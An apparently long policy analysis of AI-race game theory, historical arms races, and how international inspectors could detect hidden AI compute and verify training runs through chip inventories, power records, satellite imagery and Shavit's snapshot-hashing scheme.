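| This party holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

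### When a rival's restraint is enough

In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each party likes mutual restraint best and would race only out of fear that the other is racing. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a party, racing while its rival holds back is worth 3, mutual racing is worth 1, and holding back while its rival races is worth 0. If the party thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. The two are equal when p is 0.5, so the party does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more likely to hold back than to race.

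The required confidence is this low only because falling behind is not much worse than an open race. If holding back alone scores −10 instead of 0, holding back is worth 4p − 10(1 − p) on average, and p has to be at least 11/12, or about 0.92. Both parties still prefer mutual restraint, but a 10% doubt is enough to make them race. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the loser militarily, as Amodei fears, is in effect giving a large negative score to holding back alone.

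Verification can raise a party's confidence that its rival is holding back, and early warning reduces the harm if that confidence is mistaken. Suppose the party has an 80% chance of noticing that its rival is racing in time to join in, which would give it a score of 1 instead of −10. Holding back while the rival races then scores −1.2 on average, so the party needs to be only about 69% confident in its rival's restraint to hold back itself.

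### When cheating pays

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party would most like to race while the other holds back. A party that races scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. It therefore does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival, and even if it were certain that the rival would hold back, it would still gain by cheating. Both parties end up racing and score 1 each, though they would score 3 each if both held back.

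Restraint is the better choice only if cheating is likely enough to be caught before it gains an advantage. Suppose the other party would then start racing too, leaving the cheater with 1. If the chance of catching the cheater in time is d, cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, and restraint is worth 3. Restraint is at least as good when d is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. This threshold rises with the payoff from successful cheating. If that payoff were 20, the threshold would be 17/19, or about 89%.

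Detection also protects the party that holds back, since it can respond if its rival cheats. If both sides detect cheating equally well, then at a detection rate of one third, holding back makes sense only for a party that is certain its rival will comply. At a rate of 50%, the party needs to think the probability of compliance is at least 0.5, and at 80%, at least 0.125. Good detection turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game.

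### Which game AI resembles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could match people at most or all mental work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race to build it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so slowing down for safety always lowers its payoff. This conclusion follows almost directly from how the payoff is defined, because the definition leaves out any catastrophe that would hurt both countries.

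Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include a shared cost for added danger and find that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In their model, the country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to a normal pace while the other accelerates has a chance x, less than half, of being first. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and an assurance game if it is less than c. For example, if being first is worth 10 more than being second and x is 0.3, the game changes when c is 2.

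Even in the assurance game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates all the added danger, so the other would prevent none of it by staying cautious. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country made the danger worse.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) argues that the danger is already great enough to make the AI race an assurance game. It quotes two writers who disagree with this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the incentive to break out of any treaty would probably be too strong, and Hunter Ash thinks the chance of doom would have to be well above 50% before deterrence could work. In the essay's model, a party that builds superintelligence alone either wins or loses control of it, which is disastrous for everyone. Building alone stops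 being attractive when the chance of doom multiplied by its badness exceeds the chance of winning multiplied by its value. The threshold is a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

These figures show when a pause could hold between parties that are sure of each other, but not how sure they have to be. On the essay's assumptions, with doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a party facing exactly a 10% chance of doom should pause only if it is certain that its rival will pause. At 12% it needs to be about 81% confident, and at 20% about 44%. The essay is right that how bad it is to lose to a rival doesn't affect which game the parties are in, but it does affect how confident they need to be. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% chance of doom rises from about 44% to 71%. Ash's fear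 of losing can therefore keep two countries racing even when both would prefer a pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma, partly because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. In one of their tables, they lower the value of racing alone until it equals that of mutual restraint. But on those scores, a party loses nothing by racing against a rival that holds back and gains by racing against one that races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back still favours racing. They argue more convincingly that a race can be self-fulfilling, because a government that races in the expectation that China will race gives China a reason to do so. They judged in 2025 that no real AGI race was under way, partly because governments were investing fairly little in frontier AI.

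In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider a race between two countries in which one leads, and find four possible situations. If both countries fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it less than they fear losing, both race, most often when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, they may face an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the country behind races to overtake it. In that last case, proof of the leader's restraint would not stop the country behind from racing, because it already expects the leader to pause. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is currently limited but growing as people take the danger more seriously.

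However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a greater danger can widen the range of conditions in which rational parties deploy AGI, even though they expect to lose by doing so. A party convinced that its rival will deploy anyway faces the catastrophe whether or not it holds back. This situation differs from the assurance game mainly in what each party expects of the other, so evidence of restraint could matter.

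### Why knowing more can increase the risk

The games above leave out how capable each party is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing each other's capabilities can make rivals take more risk.

In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e measures enmity, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

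If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and neither knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, so the risk of disaster is zero. Giving up one percentage point of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. But because the team would have won half the time anyway, it would also raise its chance of causing a disaster by half a point. These effects cancel out, so the team gains nothing by reducing safety.

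If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp on safety to compensate. With these numbers, a team does best by setting its safety level at half its capability, so a team at 1.9 chooses 0.95 and a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2. The risk of disaster is highest when both teams are weak, because otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk is one in three.

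If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can't choose a safety level higher than its lead without risking defeat. Suppose the teams are at 1.9 and 1.7. The team behind could abandon safety altogether and score 1.7, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to match that score. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If the leader hadn't known how close its rival was, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.95 and run a 5% risk. Public information helps when the lead is large, since a team at 1.9 can be completely safe against a rival at 0.7. But close races are common enough to raise the average risk to five in twelve, or about 42%.

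Public information is sometimes safer than private information in this model. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, where cutting corners matters more than ability, the risk is about 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private. It is lowest, at 50%, if the teams know nothing.

### When small leads matter less

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, assume that luck also matters. Their "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 20.

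In this model, public information makes countries compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but makes them cut corners to get ahead when they discover they are close. The second effect is stronger only when small leads are decisive. In one simulation, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, it is safer to let a weak country see that it is far behind than to let it gamble on catching up. As in the earlier model, countries that don't know even their own capability never take more risk than countries that do.

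AI developers learn a fair amount about one another's capabilities by testing released models. If recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a lasting, decisive one, this knowledge could make a close race more dangerous. If followers can catch up through distillation or theft, the knowledge would do less harm and might even calm the race.

In other models, racing has causes besides ignorance and remedies besides secrecy. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn show in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) describes a bargain in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with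 it. Sometimes each side does better by keeping this bargain than by breaking it, so no outside enforcement is needed.

### Capability, compliance and intentions

Knowing how far a rival has got, or how fast it could go, is different from knowing whether it complies with an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues' warning is about knowledge of capability in a race with no agreement to check, so it does not show that verification makes races worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues say in the published version of their paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), that information works differently where agreements are possible, because each side can then base its conduct on the other's. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for all their games. A country wants to accelerate if it thinks its rival will, so a credible way to show restraint makes cooperation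 more likely.

The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate in practice because, as Daley warned, a chip count also reveals how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Inspectors' reports reassure both sides while the agreement lasts, but if it collapses, each side knows exactly how close the other is, which is the most dangerous thing to know in a decisive race. This is another reason, besides protecting secrets, to prefer checks that reveal only whether a party has kept the rule. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that verification slows the race during development but makes its last stage less stable.

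A rival's intentions are even harder to observe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a country that may soon have a decisive advantage and wants to convince its rival that it would not use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The rival doesn't know whether to believe it. Inspectors could confirm that a country had obeyed every rule during development, but not what it would do after winning.

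### The German atomic bomb

The best-known case of racing against an imagined rival began after German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Physicists who had fled from Hitler feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that it might. In 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and their scientists continued with a much smaller programme aimed mainly at building a reactor. The Allies didn't know this, and their Manhattan Project expanded enormously.

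Fear of Germany was one reason for that expansion. Another, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, was the Allies' growing confidence that a bomb would work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on opposing sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 American officials could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. Spending on the project reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944.

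In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos around the end of the year because his reason for joining no longer applied, but almost none of his colleagues followed him. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later testified that its scientists had never worked harder to speed up the work than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They tested a bomb in July, and the United States used two against Japan in August.

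Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's remark to *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. This is good evidence that ignorance helped start the project. But learning that Germany would fail did not stop it, because by then the bomb had other purposes. American leaders hoped to end the war with Japan, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The project also employed more than 100,000 people and was close to success. Knowing about Germany's failure might have mattered more in 1942, though even then officials would have had to trust that Germany would not change its plans.

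### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles.

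American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite covered more Soviet territory in one mission than all the earlier flights combined. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 missiles by then and the Soviet Union had four.

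The American build-up continued after 1961, when it should have slowed sharply if ignorance had been its main cause. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles, which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 was more than the country needed. He explained that in 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but could have built many, and American planners had insured against that possibility. Congress and the Air Force had also pressed for large numbers. Satellites could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but no agreement limited how many it would build next.

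Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its real strength. That seems too hopeful, since the United States built most of its missiles after learning how strong the Soviet Union really was. More accurate information in 1958 could still have made the early rush less urgent. The Soviet Union also kept arming after American officials announced their lead in October 1961. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and his successors built up to rough parity.

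Satellites became much more useful for restraint once the United States and the Soviet Union could use them to check compliance with the SALT I agreement of 1972. A photograph of a new silo could then show a violation, whereas before it had shown only that the other side was getting stronger.

Two of Emery-Xu and colleagues' other examples concern secrecy. Sputnik gave the United States accurate public evidence that its rival was slightly ahead, and the Americans revived their delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite less than four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and set off no race. But its neighbours could hardly have built nuclear weapons even if they had known about South Africa's, so the case is weak evidence about countries as evenly matched as the United States and China.

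### Experiments on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such races. Participants played in pairs, each choosing a safe or an unsafe step every round. A safe step moved the player forward by 1, while an unsafe step moved them forward by 1.5 and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Every unsafe step also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

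Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose the safe step more often when the maximum risk was higher. They found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and a separate measure of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

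These patterns resemble the assurance game, in which parties race largely because their rivals do. The patterns need another test, because the researchers looked for them only after their original predictions had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt both players. Players could see what their rivals had just done, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without that information. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models into the same game and adds a version with more than two companies, but it too varies the risk and not what players know about their rivals' moves.

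No published experiment or wargame on AI races appears to have varied what players know about their rivals. Researchers could do this fairly easily by letting players agree to take only safe steps, then showing some pairs only each other's position in the race and telling other pairs only whether the rival had broken the agreement. If the players who learned only about compliance took fewer risks, that would support narrow verification over general openness. Researchers could also add a group that learned neither, to estimate how much of the racing came from ignorance.

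## Whether a hidden AI programme could be found

Inspections of declared data centres can reassure a rival only if there is no large undeclared one. A government that trained a forbidden model in secret would need chips, a building, electricity, cooling, money and staff, all of which leave traces. How noticeable those traces are depends mostly on the project's size.

### What a secret training run would need

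Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates the chips and power needed for a run of 10^27 operations, which is larger than any known run of 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, and Parshall assumes it averages 40% of that. Finishing in 740 days would take about 19,800 H100s. Including its share of the server and cooling, each chip draws about 1.6 kilowatts, so the site would use 32 megawatts continuously, about as much as 26,000 American homes.

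Newer chips do the same work with less power. The table applies Parshall's assumptions to Nvidia's B200 and GB200, and adds a faster run of 100 days.

| Chip | Chips for a 740-day run | Power | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 19,800 | 32 MW | 146,000 | 240 MW |
| B200 | 8,800 | 20 MW | 65,000 | 150 MW |
| GB200 | 8,700 | 17 MW | 64,000 | 120 MW |

Many known sites are this large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW. The slow run on B200s would need about a quarter of the power of an average mine, and the fast one about twice as much.

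Parshall chose 740 days because that is about the longest run worth starting. A project that began later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer run. This limit is based on a treaty like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, under which chips and algorithms would improve much more slowly than they do now. At the present pace, the limit is about four and a half months. So a treaty that slows research also gives a small, less visible project enough time to finish.

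### Satellites and aircraft

A large data centre stands out in satellite photographs mainly because of its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, usually through rows of tall cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Infrared images can also show the waste heat. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

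The 10 MW threshold comes from one open study. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but nobody had tried to hide the data centres in that study. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state did try, inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a site from the side, but a state can keep them out of its airspace.

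Satellite images are most useful for checking other evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, permits and company publications do not by themselves show how data centres are growing, and images provide an independent check. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to their six main layers of verification.

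### Electricity records

Records from the electricity grid can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall considers a private company in the United States that splits a training run among many small sites, the smallest with 16 H100s. The institute's draft treaty would let owners keep a cluster of about that size unregistered. Such a site would draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 homes, and its use would hardly vary. Most businesses use far more power when they are open than when they are closed. In one sample of buildings whose measured use averaged 50 kW or more, only 0.8% used power that steadily, so a utility could flag a small AI site for a visit if the site had its own meter.

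Utilities have already found loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they had 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

A small site is harder to spot if it shares a meter with a large customer. Utility records can then only narrow the search, and inspectors have to visit. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 small sites, and that roughly 235,000 American premises could each hide one. Inspectors who picked premises at random would need about 2,650 visits a year, or about 6,750 in Parshall's worst case, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The US workplace safety agency makes about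 30,000 inspections a year, so either number is manageable. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 small sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 visits a year, or 40,000 in the worst case.

These estimates assume accurate meter readings, a right of entry and inspectors who always recognise a hidden site when they visit it. A state hiding its own project could falsify the readings, refuse the inspectors or generate power off the grid. Electricity records are good evidence for a government checking companies on its own territory, but a rival government would need access to the grid data and some way to check that it is accurate.

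### Money, staff and informants

The 19,800 H100s in Parshall's example would cost about $620 million at the price the institute's draft used in 2025. A company would struggle to hide that much spending from its auditors and banks. A large state could put it in a secret military budget, but its suppliers would still have records of unusual orders for chips, transformers and cooling equipment. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence.

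Staffing records may show that experienced researchers have left their jobs or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A lack of publications would be weaker evidence today, because AI companies already keep much of their research private.

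A whistleblower can reveal a secret project of any size, and the chance of exposure rises quickly with the number of people who know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting the project in any year, independently of the others. Over two years, the chance of exposure would be 33% if 20 people knew and 98% if 200 did. Splitting a project among many sites makes each site less visible but usually brings in more people. Repairs alone would keep one or two technicians busy across Parshall's 130 small sites, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual.

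A state can choose loyal staff and threaten them with prison, so the real chances are probably lower than in this example. The law at home does little to protect someone accusing their own government. They would need a private way to reach foreign inspectors, and probably a safe way out of the country for themselves and their family.

Inspectors can also interview people at declared sites, for example about colleagues who are no longer on the staff list or equipment that never arrived. Inconsistent answers may help inspectors decide where to look next, but well-prepared staff can lie.

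Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the other state's permission, and they may find a site too small for satellites to detect. But a government that accuses a rival often can't show its secret evidence without exposing the source. Other countries have reason to be wary of such accusations after the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

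### Counting chips as inspectors count uranium

A small site can look like an ordinary building, so Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips. Nuclear inspectors use a similar method. They take the amount of material a plant had at the last count, add deliveries, subtract removals, and compare the result with the amount they find.

Suppose a country declares a million AI chips, receives 300,000 more and scraps 50,000 while inspectors watch. It should then have 1.25 million. If inspectors find 1.23 million, the missing 20,000 would be enough for Parshall's example even if they were all H100s. That shortfall is only 1.6% of the expected total, so a national inventory has to be very accurate to rule out a single large run.

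In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. She judges each by its technical difficulty, the cooperation it needs, who would support it and how soon it could start, and she discusses three in detail.

The inventory list is the closest to chip counting. Nuclear plants have to tell the IAEA the type, quantity, form and location of all their nuclear material. A data centre could similarly give inspectors a confidential list of its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec thinks the idea is sound but rates its current feasibility as low, because no international body can make companies report. The institute's draft treaty would create such a body.

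She rates a database of public information highest. The IAEA's version automatically gathers news, trade announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. It labels them by country and facility, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's consent, and part of it already exists. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has located the sites of only about 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites.

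Krawec rates voluntary reporting in between. States sometimes give the IAEA more trade data than they have to, or report more often. AI companies already publish some information about their models and could add reports on incidents and compute use. These reports would reveal little about hidden sites, since anyone cheating would leave those sites out.

Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how well it would work against a determined cheat. The public database would probably be less effective against such a cheat than the compulsory inventory.

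Many of the other nuclear tools do not carry over because they measure radioactive material. An IAEA inspector can wipe a surface and find particles of uranium that someone processed there years earlier, but chips leave no such trace once they are removed. In one respect chips are easier to count than nuclear material, since each can carry a serial number. Nuclear material gets stuck in pipes, and no scale is perfectly accurate. The IAEA also compares what a state reports with what inspectors measure and what outsiders publish, and this method would suit AI well. For example, inspectors should visit a data centre if its operator declares 5,000 chips but buys enough electricity for 20,000.

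### Chips missing from the records

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but companies have already sold millions. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could find the owners of many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI has not traced. About a million would still be unaccounted for, which is their rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Smuggling makes the Chinese total particularly uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same computing power) were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had estimated that about 140,000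 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Investigators can find some chip smuggling by comparing trade records from different countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference suggests large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show where the chips went. Tracing individual shipments gives firmer evidence about far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total.

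ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total compute. Adding up legal sales, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign computers gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Estimating what Chinese companies need for their work gives 2.8 million. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the second estimate involves much guesswork.

China's growing domestic chip production causes a different problem. Nvidia and its main manufacturer, TSMC, have records of the chips they make, but those records don't include chips from Chinese factories. The factories themselves are hard to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build one able to make frontier AI chips today. Foreign inspectors would therefore know which factories to visit, but they would need China's permission to count the chips made there.

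Chinese inspectors would have the larger job, because about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress. If that share also holds for Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips, inspectors who overlooked 1% of the American stock would miss about 150,000 chips.

### Whether export controls help

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department brought in new restrictions on AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence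 to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, but sales there to American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports them.

Under the rule, the US government should learn more about who has chips outside China and who uses them. ChinaTalk had argued that the government could not know how Chinese companies use American chips unless it required providers to identify their customers. Scher and Thiergart see another advantage in export controls, because fewer governments have to join an inventory if fewer countries have many chips.

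Inside China, though, export controls probably make a shared inventory harder to compile. Smugglers have good reason to destroy the records that inspectors would need. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting how it got them and could expose its suppliers to prosecution. Negotiators might have to offer an amnesty for past purchases, which would be hard to defend in Washington.

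The November rule may also make computing harder to monitor. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the data centre's owner knows who the customer is and roughly how much compute it uses. If the company loses that access and turns to smuggled or Chinese-made chips at home, foreign governments will know less about its work. The controls do limit how many chips China can get, and therefore the size of any secret project. But the records they produce belong to the United States, and a shared inventory would need records that both governments could check.

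### How long a site could stay hidden

Two published calculations are relevant, though neither predicts when a secret site would be found. Under the first, Parshall's inspection plan, inspectors making 2,650 visits a year would have an even chance of finding one of the 130 small sites in a little under six months. This estimate applies only to a private company in a country that lets inspectors in.

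The second calculation is part of Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to control AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises it. Most existing chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and the two governments would trace others through sales records. The forecasters estimate that this would account for 98.5% of all chips. They then assume that China uses the remaining 1.5% to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way, so the agreement could survive that long even if nobody found the project.

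About 1.5% of China's present stock would be 40,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish Parshall's run in about a year. The estimate of a decade therefore holds only if a decisive advantage requires far more than one such run. The 98.5% figure also looks optimistic for the chips already in China, because estimates of smuggling vary widely. It would be more plausible if Beijing helped with the search.

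Secret nuclear sites give a rough idea of how long a state can hide a large building. Syria began work on a reactor in about 2001, and Israel identified it in 2007. Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow became public in 2009, about three years after work began. These are only the known cases, so the typical time may be longer. A secret AI project that needed a year or two of computing could finish before anyone found it.

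### A cap on gigawatts

Small hidden sites would matter less if a rule limited the total power of data centres. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. The essay argues that recursive self-improvement depends on adding enormous capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it considerably. The largest sites would be the declared ones, and they are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants because they are visible from space and give off a lot of heat.

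A state would have to build a lot of extra capacity to gain much by breaking such a cap. Half a gigawatt would power about 300,000 H100s, and a single site drawing that much power would be 50 times the size of the smallest that satellites reliably detect. Inspectors could estimate capacity from power lines, substations and cooling equipment without learning anything about the models inside. Construction usually takes a year or more, so a rival would often have time to object before the site opened.

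The cap would do little to prevent a particular dangerous training run. Parshall's run would need 20 MW on B200s, which is 2% of a gigawatt and which existing data centres could easily supply. A company could also stay under the cap while moving chips from serving customers to training, or replacing old chips with more efficient ones. By Parshall's figures, replacing H100s with GB200s would nearly double the computing done with the same power.

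The essay also predicts that chips will be easier to account for than nuclear material, because they pass through only a few factories. That is probably true of chips not yet made, but estimates of the number already smuggled into China differ by more than a factor of five.

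## Whether declared computers can be checked without exposing secrets

Once inspectors know where a country's chips are, they still have to find out what the chips compute. Reading the owner's code, data and weights would be simplest, but those are what the owner most wants to keep from a rival. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) worked out how inspectors might check a training run without seeing any of them, and many later proposals build on his design.

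### Shavit's scheme

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so during training each chip holds a slice of the weights. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work and save a copy of that slice. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would keep only a hash, a short code calculated from it. Nobody can work back from the hash to the weights, but changing a single weight would give a different hash, so the owner can't alter the copy later without being caught. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could load false weights just beforehand.

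The developer keeps a training record. It contains the data in the order the model processed them, the settings, the random numbers the run started from, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The inspectors receive only hashes of this record.

Inspectors then pick chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect its hashes, and the developer must say which training run each snapshot came from. The two sides take the matching record to a small computing cluster that both trust and that has no outside connections. Software there confirms that the record matches the hashes. It then repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. After checking several stretches this way, it tests the record against the agreed rule, for example by adding up the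 compute, and shows the inspectors only whether the run passed.

Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run to catch it, so larger runs are easier to catch. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. A run about 13 times larger would require only 60 inspections a year. To catch the smaller run anywhere among ten million faster chips worldwide, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit thinks 232 people could do that, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

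The weakest point is the training record. A developer might fabricate one that leads to the real snapshot but hides what the run was for, and Shavit knew of no method that provably prevents this. He suggests making developers hand over hashes of their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. That doesn't work when the model generates some of its own training data during the run. Using the firmware to distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, would also be difficult, so some chips would have to be exempt.

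Since 2023 researchers have made the most progress on repeating the work. They can now reproduce many models' answers exactly, and some parts of training. They have also built sensors that detect training from outside a chip, and developed cryptographic proofs that Shavit had dismissed as too inefficient for frontier training. The trusted cluster and the snapshot-taking chips are still proposals.

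### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors use recomputation to check that the declared model, code and input produce the declared output. Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original work, so they repeat a random sample. If a share *f* of the work segments is false and inspectors check *k* segments, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 1% of segments are false, checking 100 gives a 63% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance.

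| Share of segments that are false | 100 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

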